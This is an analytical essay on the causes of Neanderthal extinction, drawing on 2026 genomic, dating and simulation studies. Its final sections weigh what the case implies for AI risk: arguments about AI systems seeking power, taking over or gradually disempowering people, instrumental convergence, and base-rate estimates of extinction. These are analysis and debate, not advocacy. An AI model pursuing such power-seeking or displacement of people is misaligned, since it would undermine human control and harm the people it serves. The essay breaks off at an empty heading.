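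One Neanderthal bone from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, was dated to between 37,000 and 36,000 years ago, well after Neanderthals are usually thought to have disappeared. That date seems too recent, and Fotiadou and colleagues attribute it to contamination with varnish. The bone's maternal DNA is identical to that of another Goyet specimen dated to between 43,000 and 42,000 years ago, so they think the two are of similar age.

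Two other specimens have a more serious problem because their genetic ages conflict with their other dates. Direct dating put a Neanderthal from Grotte Mandrin, nicknamed Thorin, at 53,000 to 48,000 years old. Animal bones found with a Neanderthal tooth at Couvin in Belgium are 50,000 to 44,000 years old. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues estimated from maternal DNA alone that both individuals were more than 100,000 years old. The genetic method counts mutations, so it overestimates a specimen's age if mutations accumulated unusually slowly in its lineage.

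If Thorin lived 50,000 years ago, an old Neanderthal lineage survived in the Rhône Valley long after a different one had spread across most of Europe, making Thorin's group a strong candidate for a late isolated population. If the older genetic age is right, Thorin lived too early to be evidence about the last Neanderthals.

Dating evidence also suggests that the two populations may never have met in some places. *Homo sapiens* had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, but radiocarbon dates on bone tools suggest that they and the Neanderthals never overlapped in Belgium. *Ecosystem productivity affected the spatiotemporal disappearance of Neanderthals in Iberia* supports earlier proposals of a gap in northern Iberia between the last typical Neanderthal tools and the traditions that followed. If these gaps are real, local competition did not cause the Neanderthals' final disappearance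 there, although newcomers elsewhere could still have harmed them by cutting them off from other groups.

Better dates would not settle every question. At Arcy-sur-Cure in France, one layer contained both a Neanderthal bone and a bone that researchers attribute to *Homo sapiens*, so it is hard to say who left the tools.

### Low diversity without close inbreeding

Two genetic studies from 2026 appear to disagree about the condition of the last Neanderthals. Fotiadou and colleagues compared mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, and found that 20 of 22 late Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to one lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Cosimo Posth, one of the team, suggests that low genetic diversity may have contributed to their disappearance (Institute of Natural Sciences, *Europe's Late Neanderthals descended from a single population*).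 Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign that late Neanderthals in Belgium and France had children with close relatives, and argue against progressive genetic deterioration as a cause.

The two results are compatible because they concern different periods. If a child's parents share an ancestor, some stretches of the child's DNA are identical in both copies. Inherited DNA breaks into shorter pieces with each generation, so these stretches are long if the parents are cousins and short if the shared ancestor lived hundreds of generations ago.

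The best-preserved genome in the study comes from a Neanderthal who lived at Goyet about 45,000 years ago. Identical stretches make up between 7 and 22 per cent of it, depending on the assumed error rate, but it has no excess of long ones. It also has much less variation than the genomes of people today. This person therefore came from a population that had long been small, but their parents were not close relatives. Neanderthals from the Altai Mountains, at the eastern edge of the range, do have many long identical stretches.

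The finding about inbreeding rests mainly on the Goyet genome, the only one complete enough for a detailed test. The less complete genomes add some support, since groups at different sites in Belgium's Meuse Basin were genetically similar, as we would expect if people moved between them. The 27 Neanderthals in the study are 27 sets of remains, which came from at least 11 individuals according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026).

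The single lineage is also limited to maternal descent. The male Neanderthals whose Y chromosomes Bossoms Mesa and colleagues sequenced belonged to lines that had separated about 118,000 years ago. So most maternal lines were replaced 65,000 years ago, but some much older paternal lines survived.

The studies could still conflict over the last few thousand years of Neanderthal history. Fotiadou and colleagues infer from mitochondrial DNA that effective population size fell steeply after about 44,500 years ago. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues find no loss of diversity over time, but the Goyet individual probably lived just before the decline began, so its genome cannot rule the decline out. The evidence for the decline is not strong, because mitochondrial DNA is inherited as a unit and gives only one sample of a population's history.

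Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested for genetic deterioration by comparing early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations, and found no significant difference. Two of the comparisons came fairly close to the usual threshold for significance (p-values of 0.08 and 0.10), and with so few genomes, the tests could have missed a modest change. The result is therefore better evidence against a severe build-up of harmful mutations than against a modest one. It is consistent with simulations by Vaesen and colleagues, in which inbreeding alone endangered only the smallest populations. A specialist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also thinks the Bossoms Mesa study undermines the idea that low diversity alone caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, but doesn't rule out a genetic contribution.

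Some late groups may have been isolated even if those in the Meuse Basin were not. Most of the Neanderthals in the study shared ancestors with the Vindija Neanderthal from Croatia until about 54,000 years ago. But a woman who lived at Arcy-sur-Cure about 42,000 years ago seems to have come from a population that branched off about 131,000 years ago (margin of error 82,000 to 195,000). The tooth from Couvin belongs to the same old maternal lineage as Thorin. Even if some groups were isolated, their isolation cannot explain why the others disappeared.

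### Interbreeding that left traces on one side

Researchers can also use the genomes to test absorption. Geneticists have sequenced 13 *Homo sapiens* who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago, and according to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, all of them have Neanderthal ancestry. Four, from sites in Romania and Bulgaria, had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

Mixing therefore happened more than once. The prehistorian Ana Marín Arroyo nevertheless describes an earlier genetic study as confirming a single flow of genes from Neanderthals, between 50,000 and 43,000 years ago. Both descriptions can be right, because nearly all the Neanderthal DNA in living people comes from one shared period, and the people involved in other episodes seem to have left few or no descendants.

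Neanderthal DNA shows no trace of recent mixing with *sapiens*. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for long segments of *sapiens* DNA in ten late Neanderthals, who lived at most 500 generations after the first possible contact. Any mixing in that time should have left several segments longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest candidate measured 0.41 centimorgans, which fits much older mixing or shared ancestry better than recent mixing. Including earlier work, geneticists have examined 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years and found none with a recent *sapiens* ancestor.

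If one late Neanderthal in six had such ancestry, the chance of finding none among 16 would be about five per cent. That calculation assumes a random sample, but many of the 16 come from Belgium and France, where the two populations may not have met. Even so, gradual dilution predicts *sapiens* ancestry in nearly all of the last Neanderthals, so finding none in these 16 is further evidence against it, in addition to the Vindija genome.

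The one-sided pattern has several possible causes. Mixed children might usually have grown up among *Homo sapiens*, or those who stayed with Neanderthals might have left fewer descendants. Mixing might also have happened early and locally, before most Neanderthals had any contact with newcomers. The direction of mating, which Platt and Tishkoff used to explain the X chromosome data, could have mattered too. A study in *Science*, reported in Infobae's *Un estudio desafía la teoría sobre el ADN neandertal* (2026), attributes some of the gaps in living people's Neanderthal DNA to the direction of mating.

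If mixed children grew up among *Homo sapiens*, absorption could have happened without leaving a trace in Neanderthal genomes. But absorption could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance only if most of their families joined the newcomers, including those in northwestern Europe. The Neanderthal DNA in living people is slightly closer to the Vindija genome than to the Goyet one, which suggests that most of the mixing happened outside that region. Absorption may explain what happened to some Neanderthals elsewhere, but there is little sign of it in northwestern Europe.

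### Climate, habitat and connections

An explanation based on climate alone has to account for why Neanderthals survived earlier cold periods. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka* estimates how much land had a climate that suited them. Around the time they disappeared, this area was about as large as it had been 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they survived all three of those low points. However, their habitat had expanded less between cold phases than it had in earlier periods. They may therefore have been weaker when the last contraction began, but something other than climate probably turned it into an extinction.

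Climate explains the regional pattern better. The study of ecosystem productivity in Iberia found that typical Neanderthal tools disappeared from two northern and upland zones as plant growth and herds declined. Neanderthals lasted longer in the warmer zones, where food supplies were steadier. A *Homo sapiens* tool tradition later disappeared from the north during another decline, so bad conditions seem to have driven out both populations. The late dates from the far south remain in doubt, which weakens the evidence for late Neanderthal survival there.

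Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, compared the habitats available to Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* from 60,000 to 35,000 years ago, and the connections between those habitats. According to IFLScience, they assumed that a local group of 25 to 50 people typically used about 2,500 square kilometres in a year and kept up links with other groups. Neither climatic stress nor direct competition could fully account for the Neanderthals' disappearance. *Homo sapiens* tended to live in much better connected regions, where a group in trouble could more easily have found help or partners.

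Manners, in *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*, reports that the habitats of Neanderthals and modern humans never overlapped by more than five per cent. If so, a small competitive advantage could not have eliminated the Neanderthals across most of their range. Neutral replacement would also be doubtful, since both mechanisms require the two populations to seek the same habitat. The low figure is hard to reconcile with the similar niches that Banks and colleagues found.

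The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Two populations can tolerate the same climate and hunt the same animals while living in different places. Low overlap could also result from competition. If *Homo sapiens* drove Neanderthals out of every valley they entered, few places would have sites of both populations from the same period. A model built from site locations would then show the habitats as separate, even if Neanderthals had lived in both before *Homo sapiens* arrived.

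The number of bands that the suitable land could hold also makes replacement by chance alone less plausible. The estimated area of suitable climate never fell below 2.7 million square kilometres in the period the niche study covers. If every band used 2,500 square kilometres, that area could hold more than 1,000 bands. In the spatial version of Kolodny and Feldman's model, replacement by chance was already implausibly slow with 400 or 500 bands. Chance alone remains plausible only if most of the suitable land was empty, as it would have been if there were just a few thousand Neanderthals.

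### Timmermann's simulations

Researchers can use simulations to test whether Neanderthals would have died out without newcomers or without a cold phase, which archaeologists cannot do by experiment. In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and modern humans moving across a map and interacting while the climate changed rapidly. According to ZME Science, the model mainly assumes that the two populations competed for the same food and that a small fraction of people interbred. Timmermann could switch abrupt climate change, competition and interbreeding on and off separately. If Neanderthals still died out at the right time without one of these factors, that factor was not necessary for their extinction in the model.

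Timmermann tested the effect of Dansgaard–Oeschger events, rapid warmings followed by slower cooling that recurred throughout the last ice age. These events were not a major cause of the extinction as a whole, though they mattered regionally, especially in northern Europe. The paper's highlights, reprinted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020), also describe interbreeding as a minor contributor and attribute the rapid decline to competitive exclusion. According to the abstract, reproduced by Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020), the simulated Neanderthals died out realistically only if *Homo sapiens* were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann called the disappearance "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

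That conclusion is stronger than the simulation can support. The model assumes that both populations ate the same food, which is one of the main conditions for competitive exclusion. If the newcomers are also much better at getting that food, the Lotka–Volterra equations lead us to expect the Neanderthals to disappear. The simulation is more informative about timing. It indicates that, under these assumptions, replacement would have been too slow if *Homo sapiens* had only a small advantage, but it cannot show that they had a large one.

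### Iberian populations that seldom met

The University of Cologne's model of Iberia, by Shao and colleagues, assumes weak interaction between Neanderthals and modern humans. The team ran it for three situations, which Archaeology Magazine describes as early Neanderthal extinction, survival of a small population, and prolonged survival. In most runs, the two populations never met. When they did, interbreeding was most likely on the northern coast.

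The runs suggest that Neanderthals in much of Iberia could have disappeared without competing or mixing with *Homo sapiens*. They are weak evidence that this happened, because the team varied how long the Neanderthals survived, and an early extinction leaves less time for the two groups to meet. The climate results are more useful. Cold phases such as Heinrich Event 5 greatly reduced Neanderthal numbers but caused extinction only when the population was already fragile. This fits the long-term habitat estimates, in which Neanderthals survived earlier contractions of their habitat.

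### The Cantabria simulations

In November 2026, *Science Advances* published *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal* (Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo, 2026), a simulation of the whole of Europe led by the University of Cantabria. The researchers estimated plant growth, the quantity of large herbivores and the pressure from other predators in each area, and used these to work out how many people the land could feed. According to RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales*, their reconstruction covers 55,000 to 27,000 years ago in steps of 1,000 years. The researchers then fed the estimates into an agent-based model, which follows simulated groups individually instead of tracking only an average density.

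*What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) uses a classification tree to sort its 15,520 runs, a method that splits results into branches according to the settings that best predict the outcome. Neanderthals died out in 98.2 per cent of the 12,982 runs in one branch, so they died out in at least 82 per cent of all the runs.

Rueda (2026), in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales*, gives more of the results:

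- When the *Homo sapiens* population stayed small, Neanderthals died out in only two per cent of runs. Climate reduced their numbers and pushed them towards the west and south, but rarely eliminated them.
- When Neanderthals were highly mobile, they died out in 16 per cent of runs. The figure was much higher when they moved around less.
- Most of the extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, a range that includes the usual date for the real one.

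Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues conclude that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* made Neanderthal extinction more likely, even if *Homo sapiens* had no selective advantage. A Neanderthal group that declined could normally recover by spreading back into lost land or taking in people from neighbouring groups. Once *Homo sapiens* occupied some of that land, recovery became harder and the remaining groups lost contact with one another, much as Vaesen and colleagues had suggested, so a temporary decline could become permanent.

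Whether the newcomers had an advantage depends on how they became more numerous. Rueda reports that *Homo sapiens* reached densities up to 25 per cent higher than Neanderthals did, especially in central and eastern Europe. If they could feed more people from the same land, they had a higher carrying capacity, which is a competitive advantage in the Lotka–Volterra equations. But they would not have needed a competitive advantage if their numbers were higher only because they happened to enter good land at a good time.

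The genetic evidence fits poorly with the emphasis on isolation. Neanderthals in the Meuse Basin seem to have been fairly well connected, yet they disappeared too. They might have lost their connections in their last few thousand years, after the Goyet individual lived, or been less well connected than the *Homo sapiens* groups around them. At present, the evidence that connections decided the outcome comes mostly from models of how groups moved, and much less from the remains of their members.

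### What a simulation can and cannot exclude

A simulation can show that a cause is sufficient under stated conditions, which helps answer critics who say it could never have worked, but ruling a cause out is harder. Timmermann obtained a realistic extinction only by giving *Homo sapiens* a considerable advantage, while Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues obtained one in Cantabria without any advantage. Both results can be correct for their own models. But if the Cantabria result holds up, we cannot infer from Timmermann's model that the real extinction required such an advantage, because another plausible set of assumptions produces extinction without it.

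The same caution applies to climate, even though it was not enough by itself in several models. The Cantabria team estimated food supplies in steps of 1,000 years, and averages over such long periods can hide a few disastrous decades, or a single bad winter in which a small group could starve. Climate alone would be a more plausible explanation if better records showed short famines across the whole Neanderthal range at once.

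The percentages depend on which settings the modellers chose and how often they ran each one, so they are not probabilities of what happened in prehistory. Suppose Neanderthals die out in 2 per cent of runs with few newcomers and 98 per cent of runs with many. If modellers run equal numbers of each, the overall extinction rate is 50 per cent. If nine runs in ten have many newcomers, it is 88 per cent, although the rate for each setting is unchanged. The difference between runs with few newcomers and runs with many is therefore more informative than the overall rate.

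A match with the archaeological record is also weaker evidence when modellers used that record to build the model. They use known sites to estimate where people could live, and often use known dates to choose the model's settings. They then compare the results with sites and dates. A better test would be to build the model from evidence in some regions and use it to predict when Neanderthals disappeared from others.

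### Whether Neanderthals were less capable

Timmermann's model works only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at finding food. Degioanni and colleagues list the advantages that researchers have proposed, including greater technical skill and cognitive ability, a broader diet and larger social networks. They add that some prehistorians dispute that the first *Homo sapiens* in Europe were superior.

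Neanderthal braincases were about as large as ours but longer and lower, and we cannot infer from this shape how well Neanderthals could plan a hunt or learn a language. The archaeological evidence reviewed by Villa and Roebroeks makes a large difference between Neanderthals and modern humans in toolmaking or hunting unlikely, since both activities leave durable traces.

A fitness gap of only five per cent could come from warmer clothing, safer births or more reliable help from neighbours. The archaeological evidence therefore weakens accounts that require a large difference in skill but hardly affects the small-advantage account.

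### What specialists think

In 2021 Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt published a survey of 216 specialists, *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*. Most respondents regarded demography as the main reason for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Respondents were deeply divided about the importance of climate and of competition with *Homo sapiens*. The survey found no link between their explanations and their social and political views, which is some evidence against the suspicion that researchers read present fears into the past.

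The agreement is weaker than it looks, because "demography" may not be a cause separate from climate and competition. Two specialists could both choose it while disagreeing about whether the Neanderthals would have survived if *Homo sapiens* had stayed in Africa. The survey also predates the genomes and the continental simulations of 2026, which are some of the most relevant evidence.

Many researchers now favour several causes acting together. The biological anthropologist Shara Bailey told Live Science that "we do know what happened to Neanderthals, and it is complex". Researchers know many of the pressures the Neanderthals faced, but not how much each contributed to their disappearance or which the Neanderthals could have survived.

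### Weakened accounts and remaining combinations

The evidence has weakened several single-cause accounts. An account based on climate alone has to explain why Neanderthals survived earlier contractions of similar size. Inbreeding alone fits poorly with the Goyet genome and the lack of a clear build-up of harmful mutations. Complete absorption should have left *sapiens* ancestry in at least some late Neanderthals, unless nearly all mixed children grew up in *sapiens* groups. A large difference in intelligence or technical skill has little archaeological support.

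A small competitive advantage could still explain the replacement, but only if Neanderthal and modern human habitats overlapped more than Burke and colleagues found. Migration and chance could have been enough to cause it if there were only about 100 bands. The role of disease is hard to judge because nobody has identified an epidemic among Neanderthals, and one could have left no visible trace.

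The evidence best supports a combination of accounts in which Neanderthals were few and unevenly connected, cold phases reduced their numbers further in some regions, and *Homo sapiens* then occupied land that Neanderthals needed to recover. A modest competitive advantage for *Homo sapiens* may have sped up the replacement, and some Neanderthals joined the newcomers or had children with them. This fits the dates, the genomes and most of the simulations. It leaves open whether the newcomers needed any advantage, which is the point on which the competition and migration accounts disagree.

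### Why several models fit the same record

Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases in which several models fit the same evidence, so that the evidence cannot choose between them. Here the problem comes largely from quantities that nobody has measured. With suitable values, four quite different models can all remove the Neanderthals in about 5,000 years:

| Account | Assumption that gives about 5,000 years |
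|---|---|
| Competition | *Homo sapiens* have a fitness advantage of almost five per cent per generation |
| Migration and chance | Europe has 100 bands, and each territory changes hands about every 180 years |
| Small-population decline | Fertility among women aged 18 to 20 falls by eight per cent and stays low |
| Absorption | Newcomers take ten per cent of the places in every group each century |

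None of these values is absurd, and a better estimate of the overlap would not show which is right. Dates constrain each model but rarely rule one out, because modellers can adjust the parameters to fit. If the overlap turned out to have lasted 3,000 years, they could raise the fitness advantage, shorten the time between changes of territory, lower fertility further or increase the number of newcomers.

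The physical evidence is also ambiguous, because an abandoned cave looks much the same whether its occupants starved, failed to find partners, lost their hunting grounds or moved in with another group. The causes also affect one another, so evidence for one does not rule out the rest. Newcomers who took good hunting land, for example, would have competed with Neanderthals and also made Neanderthal groups smaller and more isolated.

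Several complete Neanderthal genomes from between 44,000 and 40,000 years ago would help separate the accounts, because they could show whether the population collapsed before it disappeared. A late Neanderthal with a *sapiens* grandparent would prove that some mixed children grew up among Neanderthals. A fitness gap of a few per cent would be much harder to detect.

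## What a prehistoric case can show about AI

Doubts about what happened to the Neanderthals affect some arguments about AI more than others. Someone can use their disappearance as an existence proof, a single case showing that newcomers can replace a population without anyone planning it. It can also count towards a base rate, which is how often such meetings end in extinction. Someone making a mechanism transfer instead checks whether the conditions that make residents lose ground in a model of the replacement also hold for people and AI systems. The first two uses depend on what happened to the Neanderthals, but a mechanism transfer can still work if the case is in doubt, because it depends only on whether the model's conditions hold.

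### The existence proof

As an existence proof, the argument runs:

1. The Neanderthals ceased to exist as a separate population.
2. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* was one of the causes.
3. Nobody planned the outcome.
4. So newcomers can replace a resident population without a plan.

The first step holds in every model, including absorption. The third is nearly as safe to assume. Some bands may have attacked their neighbours, but the two populations overlapped for dozens of generations even within France and northern Spain, so no individual could have seen the whole process, let alone directed it.

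The second step is the weak one. If cold or a small population would have driven the Neanderthals extinct anyway, *Homo sapiens* merely moved into land that was already emptying. The best-supported combination of causes includes *Homo sapiens*, so the proof probably works, but it depends on that reading of the evidence.

If the comparison with Neanderthal replacement holds, it answers one objection to gradual disempowerment, that people could lose out to AI only if someone, or some AI system, set out to defeat them. It does not show that disempowerment is likely. Because the Neanderthal case concerns the end of a population, it supports the possibility of an unplanned loss of influence only by analogy.

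### "Sometimes" and "by default"

In July 2024, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum debated how much the Neanderthal case can show about AI, below Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Matthew Barnett had argued that AI systems with values unlike ours would still have good reasons not to seize power by force. Another commenter replied that the same reasons had applied to *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals: violence was risky then too, trade would have been safer, and no single person controlled all the *Homo sapiens*. Yet the Neanderthals died out, and this commenter thought it was largely because of what *Homo sapiens* did.

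Barnett answered by separating two claims. The weaker claim is that when two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence. The stronger claim is that the more intelligent population by default develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless it shares the other's values. Barnett accepted the weaker claim and thought the Neanderthal case supported it. The original argument targeted the stronger claim, and a single extinction cannot establish what happens by default.

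Barnett also called the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent "rather weak". If so, they are a poor example even of the weaker claim. Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals* describes a brain study that supports this view. Researchers compared 13 brain regions in living ethnic Han Chinese and Americans of European ancestry. In nine of the regions, these two groups differed more from each other than Neanderthals did from the early modern humans of their time. The researchers concluded that any cognitive differences between Neanderthals and early modern humans would have fallen well within the range found among people today. The size of a brain region is a crude measure of intelligence, so the study does not prove that Neanderthals and early modern humans were equally intelligent. But if they were, and newcomers still displaced the Neanderthals, then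 newcomers can displace a resident population without being more intelligent.

The stronger claim rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals may all want the same means, such as resources and their own survival, and so come into conflict with whoever holds those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity in this way needs a strong version of the idea, and that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes that version. Carlsmith finds a related gap in the classic arguments, which assume that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. If an attempt might fail, an AI system would have to weigh what it could lose by failing and what it could gain by cooperating, and the result is much harder to predict.

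The prehistoric record does not support the idea that replacement happens "by default" either. The early *Homo sapiens* populations at Ranis and Zlatý kůň met a resident population and left no known descendants, while Neanderthals survived elsewhere in Europe for thousands of years.

Thorstad's criticism only partly weakens the argument for gradual disempowerment, which relies on the incentives of companies, governments and voters and doesn't require any AI system to seek power. But that argument is also a claim about what will happen unless people prevent it, and a single extinction cannot provide the evidence it needs about those incentives.

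### Reviving the Neanderthals

In another discussion on the forum, a commenter imagined the reverse case, in which scientists revive the Neanderthals, genetically engineer them to be smarter and stronger than us, and let them live among us. Their numbers grow until they could defeat the rest of humanity if they all joined forces. The commenter doubted that humanity would then be in much danger of extinction, at least in the near to medium term. Even if the Neanderthals' values differed a good deal from ours, the commenter argued, they probably wouldn't want to kill everyone. Anyone who predicted otherwise should explain plausibly how it would happen, and the commenter wanted the same from people who predict extinction by AI.

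One person pointed out in reply that the discussion had been about taking over the world, which need not involve extinction. They thought a takeover was reasonably likely, but that extinction was unlikely even after one. A Neanderthal takeover also did not seem very bad to them.

The thought experiment is a good test of whether superior ability alone makes extinction likely, and many people will share the commenter's intuition that it does not. We can learn much less from it about disempowerment. The engineered Neanderthals could outperform everyone else at work, in business and in politics, and within a few generations hold most of the wealth and public offices without breaking a law. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects something similar of AI systems that do not share our values. They would campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, and people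 might well gain from the trade. That future is peaceful, but it could still leave people relatively disempowered, with less influence even though they are richer.

The scenario also makes the newcomers unusually easy to live with. Revived Neanderthals would eat what we eat, raise children at our pace and have minds built much like ours. Intuitions about them may depend heavily on those similarities, which AI systems lack.

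### Freitas-Groff's base rates

A base-rate argument needs more than one case:

1. The arrival of advanced AI belongs to a class of past events, such as the arrival of a much more capable species.
2. In a certain share of those events, existing species died out.
3. Nothing we know about AI makes it unusual for the class.
4. So that share is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

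Forecasters call a group of similar past events a reference class. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects several for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. One consists of species that were much more intelligent than existing ones or that brought new abilities into an ecosystem. The paper gives average extinction rates of roughly 0.5 to 6 per cent for the 50 years after such a species arrives.

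The range is wide largely because Freitas-Groff included the human figures both as they stand and divided by the number of great ape or primate species. The division accounts for other great apes and primates, which are also intelligent but whose arrival does not seem to have wiped out any species. As far as Freitas-Groff knows, humans are the only species whose intelligence has led to widespread extinctions.

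| Species lost | Rate for humans alone | Averaged over 8 great ape species | Averaged over 450 primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large animals, soon after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, soon after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The class also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new plant-eaters did not raise it.

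Freitas-Groff then combined the estimates, getting an ordinary average of 6.7 per cent and a geometric mean, which gives small values much more influence, of 0.52 per cent. (For 50 and 0.5 per cent, the ordinary average is about 25 per cent and the geometric mean is 5.) A more detailed part of the same document gives 8.2 and 0.9 per cent, so these figures indicate only the rough order of magnitude.

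The central question is whether to count the other apes in the base rate. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. This could be evidence that greater intelligence usually does little harm to other species, in which case the apes count as harmless arrivals. Or it could mean that only something like human intelligence matters, in which case the apes are not evidence about AI and the relevant rate is closer to 50 per cent. To choose between these readings, we have to decide whether advanced AI would be more like a human or another clever ape, which is much of what the base rate was supposed to help us decide.

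Critics call this problem "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. For AI, the more weight we give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried we should be.

Extinction is also the wrong outcome to use for gradual disempowerment. Freitas-Groff's other measure, the share of resources that newcomers take, is closer. Across all the reference classes, which include governments, corporations and earlier inventions, the estimates for AGI's control of the resources people now have range from 5 to 60 per cent, with means of about 16 to 26 per cent. The corresponding means for human extinction by 2070 are 0.03 to 4 per cent. AI could control resources while people still decided what it did with them, so the larger figures are not estimates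 of disempowerment either. Freitas-Groff expects the risk of permanent disempowerment to lie between the extinction and resource figures.

### Other human species as a reference class

None of these figures includes the Neanderthals. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user Linch suggested that other human species would make a better reference class than animals in general. People and AI systems might compete for many of the same resources, as two human species did, whereas people and elephants compete for much less.

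Freitas-Groff largely agreed, but had left the class out because its base rate was so unclear. Claims that *Homo sapiens* drove many other human species extinct seemed not to hold up, except possibly for the Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, a small-bodied human from the Indonesian island of Flores. The evidence on *Homo floresiensis* was thin. Freitas-Groff found climate change the best-supported cause for most of the others. Some populations had interbred with *Homo sapiens*, which did not count as dying out. That left perhaps one case among about 18 species of the genus *Homo*, or six per cent, close to the figures Freitas-Groff already had. Because the figures were similar, Freitas-Groff had given the general species class extra weight in the original estimates instead of adding a separate number.

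Leaving the class out was sensible, because both the numerator and the denominator of the six per cent are uncertain. The numerator falls from one to zero if climate killed off the Neanderthals, and may rise to two or more if we count populations that ended through absorption. The denominator is doubtful because many of the 18 species disappeared before *Homo sapiens* could have met them. If only four had lived alongside our species, one replacement would make the rate 25 per cent.

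*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, another forum post, by a user called kpurens, argues from the large animals that vanished soon after people reached new continents. One commenter added that humans had "out-competed, displaced, and extinguished" every other human-like species since our line split from that of the chimpanzees, and predicted that we would probably go extinct too if advanced AI became our ecological competitor. But those species include *Ardipithecus*, which lived more than four million years ago, so *Homo sapiens* can't have caused its extinction. The fact that all the other lines are extinct doesn't show that we caused their extinction, which the commenter assumes.

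The post also includes a more hopeful case. In Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans over a very long time, far fewer died out than on other continents. Residents may therefore fare better when they have time to adapt to newcomers.

### Extinction theories and the fears of their time

People may also prefer one account of the Neanderthals because it reflects their own worries. The historian Peter Sahlins makes this argument in *Neanderthals Among Us*. An excerpt from the book, *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (Sahlins and Osborne, 2026), presents theories of Neanderthal extinction as projections of modern fears. In Popular Archeology, Sahlins writes that people have used the Neanderthals as a mirror to examine human violence, what makes us human and threats to our survival. The traditional story, in which clever newcomers with better weapons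 conquer primitive natives, was already familiar as a "colonial fable".

Both journalism and science provide examples. An article in Sapiens quotes a tabloid headline warning that a magnetic catastrophe "that wiped out Neanderthals" is about to happen again. The headline refers to a brief weakening of the Earth's magnetic field about 42,000 years ago. Nautilus' *Our Neanderthal Complex* quotes a 1933 museum guide that described the seat of the "higher faculties" in the Neanderthal brain as not fully developed, and links this image of Neanderthals as savages to accounts of their extinction. Peeters and Zwart see present-day researchers still searching for some minimal difference that separates Neanderthals from us. Someone committed to finding that difference may also find competition a more convincing explanation for the extinction than chance.

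If Sahlins is right, a theory's popularity is poor evidence for it. This applies to AI too, because someone who already fears displacement by machines may favour the account of Neanderthal replacement in which a slightly better competitor quietly takes over, and then cite that account as independent support for the fear.

But the motives behind a theory do not make it false. An archaeologist's fears do not change the radiocarbon in a bone. The 2021 survey of specialists found no link between their politics and their explanations of Neanderthal disappearance, but it could not have detected the influence of a fear that nearly all of them shared.

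Sahlins's argument is therefore a reason to be careful with existence proofs and base rates, which require us to decide what happened to the Neanderthals. It is weaker against a mechanism transfer, because we can check the mechanism's conditions without settling the history. Fear could still influence which mechanism people choose to examine.

### Transferring a mechanism

"How can we avoid meeting the Neanderthals' fate?" asks Popular Science's *What Modern Humans Can Learn From The Neanderthals' Extinction*, and answers that it depends on what you think wiped them out. For a mechanism transfer, it does not. The argument is:

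1. In a model, residents lose ground whenever certain conditions hold.
2. Those conditions hold for people and AI systems, once we have found counterparts for births, food and territory.
3. The model leaves out nothing that would change the result.
4. So people lose ground to AI systems.

The first step is mathematical, because the conditions for exclusion in the Lotka–Volterra equations would be the same even if cold had killed every Neanderthal. The other steps are claims about AI. Several mechanisms could apply to AI at once, or none might, regardless of which one removed the Neanderthals.

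Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article, includes an argument about AI that doesn't rely on Neanderthals. It describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One state devotes itself to its people's every need. The other spends less on them and more on resources and technology, so it grows more powerful, may take over its rival and might eventually dispense with its people. The conclusion depends on three conditions, each of which a doubter can examine directly: people contribute nothing, looking after them slows growth, and the states compete so fiercely that slower growth is dangerous.

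The drawback of this independence is that a model can be mathematically correct and still leave out whatever matters most. In models of Neanderthal replacement, for example, the residents do not pass laws, organise strikes or switch anything off. A well-supported prehistoric case would at least show that the mechanism can work among real people. Without one, more of the argument has to rest on evidence about AI itself.

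### How AI systems differ from *Homo sapiens*

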